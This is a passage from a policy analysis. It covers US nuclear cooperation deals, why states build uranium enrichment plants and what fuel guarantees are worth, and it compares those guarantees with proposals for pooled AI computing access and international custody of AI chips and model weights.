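The agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both chambers pass a resolution against it. Trump could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds majorities. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force later that month. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress could still hinder it through legislation, oversight and the budget.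 The White House also says nuclear cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords. The agreement could therefore be in force for some time before anyone starts the study.

### South Korea's request

South Korea built Barakah and was chosen to make its fuel, but it cannot enrich American-supplied uranium for its own reactors without American consent. Its current 123 agreement, from 2015, allows enrichment below 20% if a joint commission approves. The United States long opposed using that option, but in a joint statement with South Korea in November 2025 it supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing.

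Progress has been slow. The first talks took place on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. They also covered South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which would need a separate agreement because their use is military. In July Newspim, a Korean news agency, reported that working-level negotiations on enrichment were moving much more slowly than expected. The two governments were still discussing a revised agreement in September, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports that in late October an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but that "there are a lot of issues".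 By early December neither government was known to have announced a revised agreement.

| | Emirates | South Korea | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 2009 | 2015 | 2026 |
| Enrichment | Forbidden on its territory | Below 20% if a joint commission agrees | Up to 5%, later perhaps 20%, if both governments agree after studies |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Already in force | Not required |
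| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force; South Korea wants wider rights | Before Congress; expected to take effect within weeks |

South Korea's request does not affect the Emirati equal-terms clause, which covers only the Middle East, but the Saudi agreement almost certainly will once it is in force. It would give Saudi Arabia a route to enrichment without requiring the Additional Protocol, while the Emirates is banned from enrichment and must have the protocol. The Arms Control Association says the Emirates could seek to renegotiate, though the country is not publicly known to have done so. Equal terms would give it only a joint study and possible American consent, and it would have to change its own 2009 law to use them. It might decide that its reputation is worth more than equal terms, or use the clause to bargain for something else.

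### Should the United States insist on the ban?

The best argument for the ban is the "red light" argument of 1946. Any enrichment plant in the Emirates would be a violation, whatever its purpose, whereas in Saudi Arabia inspectors would have to judge what the government intended to do with an authorised plant. The black box would not settle this, because Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down.

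Each exception also makes it harder to refuse the next request. Otaiba warned that other states in the region could ask for whatever Iran got, according to The Algemeiner's *UAE Official Says US in Driver’s Seat for Stronger Iran Deal* (2021). Conversely, Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to.

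Opponents of a strict rule argue that the buyer will go elsewhere. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards. If it did, the United States would lose the sale, its consent rights over the fuel and the extra inspections. The NPT permits Saudi Arabia to enrich under ordinary safeguards, so refusing an agreement would not by itself prevent an enrichment plant. If the reported ten-year wait is real, the agreement might delay one.

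The threat is believable for reactors, as Jordan's choice of Russia showed, but much less so for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite their nuclear cooperation with it. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for the recipient to have an Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before such a transfer. Russia also likes to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life and would lose that business if the customer made its own. Saudi Arabia might be less likely to enrich if it bought Russian reactors and fuel than if it carried out a joint study with the United States.

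The United States could reasonably drop the ban on enrichment for a country that shows no interest in it, since insisting would mean giving up a sale to prevent something unlikely. Saudi Arabia is the strongest case for insisting, because it has announced that it wants to enrich and has threatened to build a bomb under certain conditions. The United States should have required at least the Additional Protocol.

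## Whether fear of losing supply explains national enrichment

A fuel guarantee can keep a government from building an enrichment plant only if the government wants the plant to make fuel. Officials nearly always say this is the purpose, so the plant's size, when it was built and which reactors it could have supplied are better evidence of motive.

### Why states built enrichment plants

The size of an enrichment plant helps indicate its purpose, because a bomb takes far less enrichment than a year's fuel for a reactor. Enriching natural uranium to make 25 kg of 90% uranium, enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU). A plant that could do this once a year could supply only about 3% of the fuel a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs annually.

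The table covers the states that have built enrichment plants or seriously tried to. Most of the capacities come from *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007), a survey by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The motives are judgements based on the wider record.

| State | Plants, with capacity in SWU a year | Motive the record best supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China | Military plants first, commercial ones later | Weapons, then commerce |
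| Germany, Netherlands | Gronau, 1.8 million; Almelo, 3.5 million | Commerce, and less dependence on American enrichment |
| Japan | Rokkasho, 1.05 million installed | Fuel security |
| South Africa | Y-Plant, 10,000; Z-Plant, 300,000 | Weapons for the first, fuel security for the second |
| Brazil | Aramar, 9,000; Resende, 120,000 planned | Prestige and naval fuel, with some fear for supply |
| Argentina | Pilcaniyeu, 20,000 | Prestige and hedging |
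| India | Rattehalli, 4,000 to 10,000 | Naval fuel |
| Pakistan | Kahuta, 15,000 to 20,000 | Weapons |
| Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Secret programmes; Libya's never operated | Weapons |
| Iran | Natanz, designed for 250,000 | Disputed; sovereignty and a weapons option fit best |

Fear of losing supply is the leading motive for at most two of these 17 states, Japan and South Africa, and in South Africa only for the second plant.

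Pakistan is the clearest case of a country whose enrichment is not explained by fear of losing supply. When it began its weapons programme, its only power reactor was a Canadian design that ran on natural uranium, so it had no use for enriched fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) traces the programme to Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971. After India's 1974 test, Pakistan asked the United States for a security guarantee and did not get one. In 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 fighter aircraft to give up reprocessing, but this also failed.

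The United States did cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but India kept it running by finding other sellers. India's enrichment plant at Rattehalli, which outside analysts believe makes submarine fuel, is much too small to supply Tarapur.

South Africa's Z-Plant is the best evidence that a fuel cut-off can lead a country to build an enrichment plant. The country's two large French-built power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town, needed about 250,000 SWU a year, and the United States would not export fuel for them. The Z-Plant's capacity matched that need. Its process used too much electricity ever to compete commercially, and the plant closed in 1995, once South Africa could buy fuel abroad again. But the smaller Y-Plant had already made the uranium for six nuclear weapons, which a fuel guarantee would not have prevented.

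Brazil was interested in enrichment long before the United States stopped taking enrichment orders in 1974. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2015) show that Washington blocked a German sale of centrifuges to Brazil in 1954. Fear of losing supply seems to have led Brazil to turn to West Germany after the 1974 decision, but Cleary adds that the military government valued independence and prestige and wanted to overtake Argentina. When the German technology performed poorly, Brazil developed centrifuges in its own secret programme. The navy designed the machines at Resende, and the government says that it wants to fuel a nuclear submarine. According to Laughter, the plant at full size would meet about half the needs of Brazil's two power reactors.

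Argentina's military government built its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in secret. Officials later explained that the United States had stopped supplying enriched uranium for research reactors, which was a real grievance. But a research reactor like Tehran's needs less than 300 SWU a year, and Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium. With a capacity of 20,000 SWU a year, the plant could have enriched enough uranium for about four bombs annually, but it worked badly and produced only small amounts of LEU. One reported reason for reviving it in 2006 was to make Argentina a supplier to other countries.

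Japan imports most of its energy and has no known weapons programme, so its concern about supply is believable. But its enrichment plant at Rokkasho has done little to relieve that concern. Centrifuge faults had cut the plant's capacity to 300,000 separative work units (SWU) a year by 2007, when Japan's reactors needed more than 6 million SWU a year in normal operation. Japan was probably paying for the plant as much to keep the technology as to secure its fuel.

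South Korea has never built an enrichment plant, although its scientists enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in unauthorised laser experiments in 2000. In 1970 the United States told South Korea that American forces there would shrink from 63,000 to 42,000. During the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant because it wanted a weapons option, but it gave up the purchase after Washington threatened to withdraw the remaining troops and end its civilian nuclear assistance. Cleary concludes from cases like this that a country's overall relationship with the United States matters more than any offer of fuel.

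### When a national plant would pay

A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 140,000 SWU of enrichment a year. This costs $28 million at $200 per SWU, which is near the 2025 spot price, and $14 million at $100 per SWU, which is well above the price before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The cost of a small national plant is harder to estimate, because few governments publish theirs. In 2023 Orano budgeted about €1.7 billion, or roughly $1.85 billion, to add 2.5 million SWU of annual capacity to its French plant. Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, since a small plant still needs roads, guards, laboratories and a licence. For a plant of capacity C, this gives

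K = $1.85 billion × (C / 2.5 million)^0.6

An owner who borrowed at 8% over 30 years and spent another 4% of K a year on running the plant would pay about 13% of K a year in total. The last column doubles this for a country that has to develop its own centrifuges.

| Reactors of 1,000 megawatts | Yearly enrichment bill at $100 per SWU | Yearly enrichment bill at $200 per SWU | Yearly cost of a plant using proven centrifuges | Yearly cost if the plant is twice as expensive |
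|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 million | $28 million | $43 million | $85 million |
| 4 | $56 million | $112 million | $98 million | $196 million |
| 10 | $140 million | $280 million | $170 million | $340 million |
| 16 | $224 million | $448 million | $225 million | $450 million |

With proven centrifuges and a price of $200, a plant pays for itself if it supplies about three reactors. If the price falls to $100 or the plant costs twice as much, it must supply about 16. If both happen, it must supply more than 90, roughly the size of the American fleet. These thresholds are rough. The formula may overstate how many reactors a small plant needs, because centrifuges come in modules. But it may understate how many a newcomer needs, because Orano was extending an existing site with machines that already worked, which no newcomer could do.

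South Korea, with about 26 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, has a reasonable commercial argument for an enrichment plant. Brazil, with two reactors, and Iran, with one, do not. The Emirates, with 5.6 gigawatts, would save money only if somebody sold them good centrifuges and prices stayed high for decades.

### What insurance is worth

A country might still accept a loss on its enrichment plant to secure its fuel supply. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If replacement electricity costs $60 more per megawatt-hour than nuclear fuel, a year without fuel would cost about $470 million. The cost could be much higher if the country had blackouts.

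If the chance of such a year is 1% annually, full protection is worth about $4.7 million a year. A plant for a single reactor would cost $15 million to $57 million a year more than buying enrichment at $200 per SWU, so it makes sense as insurance only if the annual chance is above 3% at the low end of that range or 12% at the high end.

A stockpile is cheaper than an enrichment plant. A year's LEU for one reactor costs perhaps $90 million at recent prices, including the natural uranium, and tying up that money at 8% costs about $7 million a year. A plant still needs natural uranium, which foreign governments can also cut off, as Canada did in 1977.

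Stockpiling fuel compares less well with enriching uranium at home if a government expects a long period of isolation. Ten years of fuel would cost about $900 million, and financing it would cost about $72 million a year at first, more than the loss on either plant. South Africa, which mined its own uranium and faced sanctions with no obvious end, had good reason to build an enrichment plant.

Most governments do not expect anything like this, so the guarantee is worth a few million dollars a year to a country with one reactor. A government that highly values enrichment for other reasons will not give it up for that amount.

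### Studies of what makes proliferation more likely

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether "sensitive" foreign nuclear assistance spreads weapons. He defined this as help with weapon design, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and identified 12 recipients in data covering 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model, which estimates how different factors change a country's risk of acquiring weapons in a given year. Recipients' risk was about eight times that of similar countries that received no such assistance. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients' risk was about four times that of non-recipients.

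The main weakness of Kroenig's finding is the small number of cases. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive nuclear help. The standard error in his main model implies that recipients were between about two and 28 times as likely to acquire weapons as other countries, at 95% confidence. The result held when he removed each of the three countries in turn. He also compared recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry and rivalries. But a government that secretly wants a bomb is more likely to seek sensitive help, and matching on public data cannot fully correct for that.

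Kroenig's definition also leaves out research reactors, so it counts India as having received no sensitive help, although the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion came from an imported research reactor. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used a broader measure, more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even training scientists or supplying power reactors made the recipient countries more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them, especially if they faced security threats.

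If Fuhrmann is right, a fuel guarantee could do some harm by encouraging more countries to start nuclear programmes. Kroenig disagrees about the size of the danger and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that help with a light-water reactor, for example, poses less of a threat than sensitive assistance. Fuhrmann's study also has trouble separating cause from effect, because a government interested in weapons may sign civilian agreements to gain expertise or cover. His finding supports attaching conditions to reactor sales, but it is weak evidence that ordinary power stations lead to nuclear weapons.

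Both studies measure weapons, while a fuel guarantee is meant to prevent enrichment plants. Research on "latency", the capacity to make bomb material, is more relevant. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, compiled a dataset covering 1939 to 2012. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a later study that uses it, counts 31 states that have at some time been able to enrich or reprocess, against 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons. The 13 presumably include the three former Soviet republics that inherited theirs. Most states that could make bomb material therefore never had nuclear weapons, so a new enrichment plant does not prove that a state has a weapons programme.

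The 31 states are a mixed group, though, and the count includes reprocessing as well as enrichment. Sagan (2010) criticised looser counts, such as Greenpeace's claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months. Fuhrmann's data record whether each of 253 plants had foreign help, served military purposes or may have been secret. Researchers can use the data to identify military plants, but not to distinguish civilian plants built as insurance against losing supply from those built for prestige.

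### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Export controls and fuel guarantees are supposed to work together, with controls making enrichment difficult and guarantees making it unnecessary. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that enrichment is no longer difficult enough. He studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concludes that nearly any state could now build basic 1960s-type centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials.

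Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, cites an estimate that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year might cost as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. If so, a government that wants a bomb doesn't need a civilian fuel programme and gains nothing from a fuel guarantee.

Older American studies partly support Kemp. A contractor's report released by the National Security Archive concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant. But the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* also includes an estimate that the least industrial countries would take about eight years and need help from a more advanced one. Industry has spread since then, as Kemp argues, but not every government can manage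 a long research programme. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

The best-known programmes also used foreign designs and parts. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace these programmes back through Pakistan to the Netherlands. The countries involved might eventually have succeeded alone, but the foreign technology surely saved them time.

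Kemp's argument applies to a small military plant. Making reactor fuel takes many more machines, which must run reliably for years at a competitive cost, and Japan struggled with this despite its advanced industry. Export controls may therefore still keep some countries from producing fuel commercially, even after the controls can no longer be relied on to prevent a bomb. Kemp recommends addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as insecurity and status, and does not include fuel supply among them.

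### Which states a guarantee could sway

A supply guarantee is most likely to work for a state that has a few reactors, good reason to doubt its suppliers and no interest in a weapon. It should also come early, before the state has centrifuge engineers and a budget, and before enrichment becomes a matter of national pride. Brazil before 1974 came fairly close to meeting these conditions, although it was already interested in centrifuges. A firm American supply contract might have delayed its enrichment programme or made it harder to justify at home, but probably would not have stopped the navy from pursuing it.

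States with few reactors and friendly suppliers would mostly forgo enrichment even without a fuel guarantee, so their restraint is weak evidence that the guarantee works. States with many reactors have commercial reasons to enrich even if their supply is secure. A state seeking a bomb might accept the guaranteed fuel and still build a small enrichment plant elsewhere.

Telling these groups apart is difficult because a government that never builds a plant seldom explains why. A government's purchases offer one clue. If it fears a cut-off, it should first sign contracts with several suppliers, stockpile fuel and arrange for a second company to make its fuel assemblies, since these steps are cheaper than building an enrichment plant. If it skips all of them and asks for centrifuges, security of supply is probably not its main concern.

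The timing of interest in enrichment can also help test whether fear of losing supply drives it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks, because Russia has a large share of the market and the United States has banned Russian uranium. If supply is the motive, this interest should be strongest among countries that depended on Russia, and should fade as Western plants expand or a guarantee becomes available. If it grows mainly in countries with nuclear-armed rivals, whatever happens to the fuel market, that would suggest security is the motive instead.

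The most direct evidence would be cabinet papers from governments that considered an enrichment plant and dropped it. Officials would have had to compare its cost with the alternatives, so if a fuel supply guarantee influenced their decision, it should appear in their reasoning. Australia's papers would be useful, though the country had no power reactors to fuel when it ended its centrifuge research in 1983 without building even a pilot plant. A better test would be a country with reactors, an unreliable supplier and a serious enrichment proposal that it abandoned after receiving an offer of fuel. None of the countries in the table fits that description.

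## Guaranteed access to pooled AI computing power

Researchers have proposed a bargain for artificial intelligence that resembles a nuclear fuel guarantee. States would accept limits on the AI systems they build in return for chips, time on chips located elsewhere, or the use of a finished system. Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, would take the place of enriched uranium.

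The comparison depends on how few companies can make the chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The governments with jurisdiction over those companies can therefore offer or refuse access to chips.

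### What the proposals offer and ask

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to analyse when such a bargain would hold. In its model, two states are racing towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. In each round, both decide whether to fund research, which may lead to a useful discovery, the breakthrough itself or an accident that harms both. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

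The leader is then certain to arrive first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for it. But the two will often agree only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses the deal because it still has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer needs a deal, so they agree only when the gap is two. The numbers are artificial, but they illustrate the general problem that a state gets a good offer only while it is a credible rival.

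The leader could also pay the laggard to stop. In some versions of the model this fails, because a laggard that does no research falls further behind each year until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before the payments end, so the leader plans to stop paying sooner, and so on until neither will sign a deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race.

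Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate the laggard with online access to its AI, but they do not model this. Access would probably work much like cash, since users learn little about how to build the system. This is a problem for an AI version of a fuel guarantee, because in the model the leader keeps its promise because the laggard could go back to building, and a fuel guarantee is meant to let that ability decline.

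The paper presents the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of the bargain. Civilian nuclear help made the treaty easier to accept, but the negotiators left out any duty to supply fuel, so the treaty is a weak precedent for guaranteed access.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership and access to states that regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. It names the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 as possible models. The Collaborative is much closer to the bank, because it would leave companies' own laboratories in place.

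*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more demanding arrangement, in which members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and help keep dangerous systems from non-members. Poorer members could choose among subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity, training programmes and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" also relies on the threat of cutting off chips. A new international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the best chips.

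For most countries, Belfield's agreement would turn computing power they can now buy into a reward. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn of this tactic, in which a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Developing countries made a similar complaint about nuclear export rules in the 1970s.

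In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models. According to Dennis and colleagues, the body proposed the fund to support development and self-determination, so it is closer to the IAEA's technical assistance than to an offer of access in exchange for restraint. Governments have since agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as a place to work out terms.

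### Chips, hours and finished models

AI models need computing power for training and for running. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the model then takes a little computing for every answer. A pool could supply computing power for either use, or hand over the chips themselves.

| What the pool hands out | What the recipient can do | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What happens after a cut-off |
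|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train or run anything, within the limits of any built-in controls | Centrifuges on its own soil | It keeps the chips |
| Hours on shared chips | Train or run whatever the operator permits | A share in a foreign enrichment plant | It loses the hours but keeps any weights it has copied out |
| Use of a finished model | Ask for answers, within the provider's rules | Reactor fuel | Service stops at once |

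Even a fairly small pool could train a substantial model. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of that speed, they perform

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. This pool could perform that many in about 58 days, and could perform the number used to train GPT-2, from 2019, in under nine minutes. One 90-day turn would stay below 10^26 operations, a threshold at which several governments have considered extra scrutiny, but four turns in a row would exceed it. The operator would therefore have to track each country's total use.

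A customer who rents hours on shared chips has more freedom than a shareholder in Eurodif did, because the customer chooses which programs to run. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the operator could classify what customers run to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

The same 10,000 chips could instead run a finished model. A model that uses 100 billion of its weights at a time needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to read or write each token (about three quarters of an English word). If the chips average 10% of their top speed, they can process about 430 billion tokens a day, enough for ten million people to use 43,000 each, or about 1.3 million each a month.

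This allowance would be valuable to many people. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a million input tokens and a million output tokens on one leading model cost about $18 in total, or 9% of monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and free tokens would not reach most of the people who could least afford them, because only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

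Metered use resembles fuel supply because the customer gets the output without the means of making it. However, low-enriched uranium is harmless to others until someone enriches it further, while an advanced model might help a customer plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen straight away. Ho and colleagues similarly warn that their Collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The provider of a finished model would have to monitor how customers use it, and governments may not want a foreign body to see their ministries' queries.

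### How compute differs from uranium

Unlike reactor fuel, chips can be reused. Ten thousand chips could serve a different country every three months, while the bank in Kazakhstan has to buy new uranium after every sale. But computing time cannot be stored, so a pool that promises help in an emergency must either keep chips idle or take them away from other users when the emergency comes. It would be cheaper to rent the chips out on contracts that let the operator reclaim them at short notice than to keep them idle.

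Chips also lose value as they age, whereas the uranium that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 can still fuel a reactor. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million, twice what donors gave for the fuel bank. If the chips stayed useful for five years, they would lose an average of $60 million in value a year, even if nobody used them.

Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, or 2 × 10^29 operations. The pool in the example would need about 1,600 years for that. Over seven years, this is growth of about 3.7 times a year, so a pool big enough to train a leading model today could supply only about 7% of the computing needed for one two years later. A guarantee of a fixed number of chips would therefore soon be worth little. A guarantee of access to a model no more than, for example, a year behind the best would keep its value,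 but it would oblige the supplier to share systems that do not yet exist.

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million. At that rate of decline, training a model to match it four years later would cost about $800,000. This makes sharing less expensive, but it also makes a state's promise not to train such a model easier to break.

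For a state that depends on a supplier, the most serious difference is probably how quickly it can be cut off. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already in it, and its owner can keep more in a warehouse, whereas a provider can end remote access to AI the same day it decides to. Dennis and colleagues worry that a country might come to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and that the supplier could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed an unrelated policy.

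Putting the chips in the recipient's own country would reduce this danger, but O'Keefe points out that the state could then leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Remote access is therefore safest for the supplier, even though the recipient would be better protected by a delivery it can keep. Finished nuclear fuel delivered in advance can satisfy both sides, but the most advanced AI systems have no close equivalent. Sharing could also speed up a race by bringing a laggard closer to the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that under some conditions a laggard uses a risky technology only once it has caught up.

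Open-weight models come close to guaranteeing access to somewhat less advanced systems, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Dennis and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's Llama 2 in more than 150 countries, and in early 2025 they judged the best open-weight models to be fairly close to the best closed ones. No supplier can recall a copy that a government already has. A state that fears losing access can store several of these models and buy enough chips to run them. This costs far less than training its own, much as a fuel stockpile costs less than an enrichment plant.

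Open weights weaken the proposed bargain because recipients have less need of a guarantee and suppliers have less to withhold. However, companies may stop publishing their best models. Stored copies would then become outdated, and a pool would be more valuable.

### Bilateral supply

Restraint would matter most from states that could plausibly build advanced AI themselves. Dennis and colleagues put the United States and China in the lead and say companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are also trying. Most other countries have no such programme, so they would give up little by promising restraint, just as the Emirates gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium.

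The United States has already begun to supply some of these states directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to many of them. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that critics, including the American chip industry's association, considered the system unrealistic and unenforceable. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states".

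The same month, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In July Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. In November his government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. Together, the approvals cover up to seven times as many chips as the pool in the example, and newer ones.

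These deals offer a similar bargain of access for restraint. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", which is close to the argument Eisenhower's successors made for supplying reactor fuel. It also supported data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the host countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

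Countries with money or strategic importance will probably get computing power through bilateral deals rather than a pool, because the AI deals have the same head start that American reactor agreements had over the IAEA in the 1950s. A pool could still protect these countries in a dispute with the United States, but a government that has just secured tens of thousands of chips has little reason to say it expects a dispute.

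Poorer countries get much less from these arrangements. The US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish benefits that spread through markets from those shared deliberately. A pool could be useful where markets do not reach, but it would then mainly be development aid, since its members would have few AI projects to restrain.

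### When suppliers have withdrawn access

Suppliers have already cut customers off. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting their software to its models. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but said in July that it would allow sales again. That month Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

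The Chinese cases are poor evidence of demand for a pool, because the suppliers wanted to keep advanced AI from China and would have excluded China from any pool they controlled. The Nayara case involved ordinary office software, but it is closer to the kind of interruption a guarantee would cover. An American company stopped serving an Indian one because of European sanctions that India had not adopted. Indian officials could reasonably ask whether the same might happen to an AI service.

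Governments that worry about being cut off from AI computing power have mostly turned to their own resources. India's national AI programme builds on open-source models, and the European Union and Britain have paid for public supercomputers. These projects also serve industrial policy and research, so fear of a cut-off is only part of the reason for them. Still, states seem to prefer owning some computing power to relying on a promise of access.

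A pool would have to offer better protection than the companies do. If its chips were in a country that had imposed sanctions on a customer, the operator would have to comply, as Microsoft did. The host country would need to agree in advance to waive restrictions on access, as Kazakhstan did for exports of the IAEA's uranium. The governments that control the chips' spare parts and software would need to do the same.

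## International custody of AI chips and model weights

A pool of computing power would leave AI companies free to keep building stronger systems on their own chips. Some researchers want to remove that freedom by having an international body either build the most advanced AI itself or supervise every site where anyone else could. Their plans are closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to the uranium bank in Kazakhstan. These researchers also worry less about reassuring buyers than about someone soon building an AI that people cannot control.

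### Two plans for custody

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a single laboratory with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. It would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium under a global cap on computing power.

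Two years later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. The treaty would ban building the most advanced AI systems until researchers knew how to control them, which might take decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

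| | MAGIC, 2023 | Draft treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above about 10^24 operations outside the laboratory | Approval needed above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Who holds the chips | The consortium holds its own; other owners keep theirs | Owners keep them, in declared sites under inspection |
| Who holds the weights | The consortium holds those of the most advanced models | Developers, but the technical body can demand copies from approved training runs |
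| Who can refuse | The consortium vets all research before sharing it, even with members | American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a run that needs approval |

MAGIC's members would give up the right to build advanced AI but would receive its results, such as new medicines, once staff had judged them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule for these decisions, so a member could not know in advance who might deny it those results. In a footnote, they also suggest a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while staff monitored what they ran.

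### Depositing and counting chips

The draft treaty explains in detail how chips would come under supervision:

1. Within 120 days, each government finds every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It gives the technical body a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days.
2. Large data centres stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.
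3. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show what the chips are doing. If inspectors cannot rule out forbidden uses, the operator must switch the chips off.
4. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
5. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

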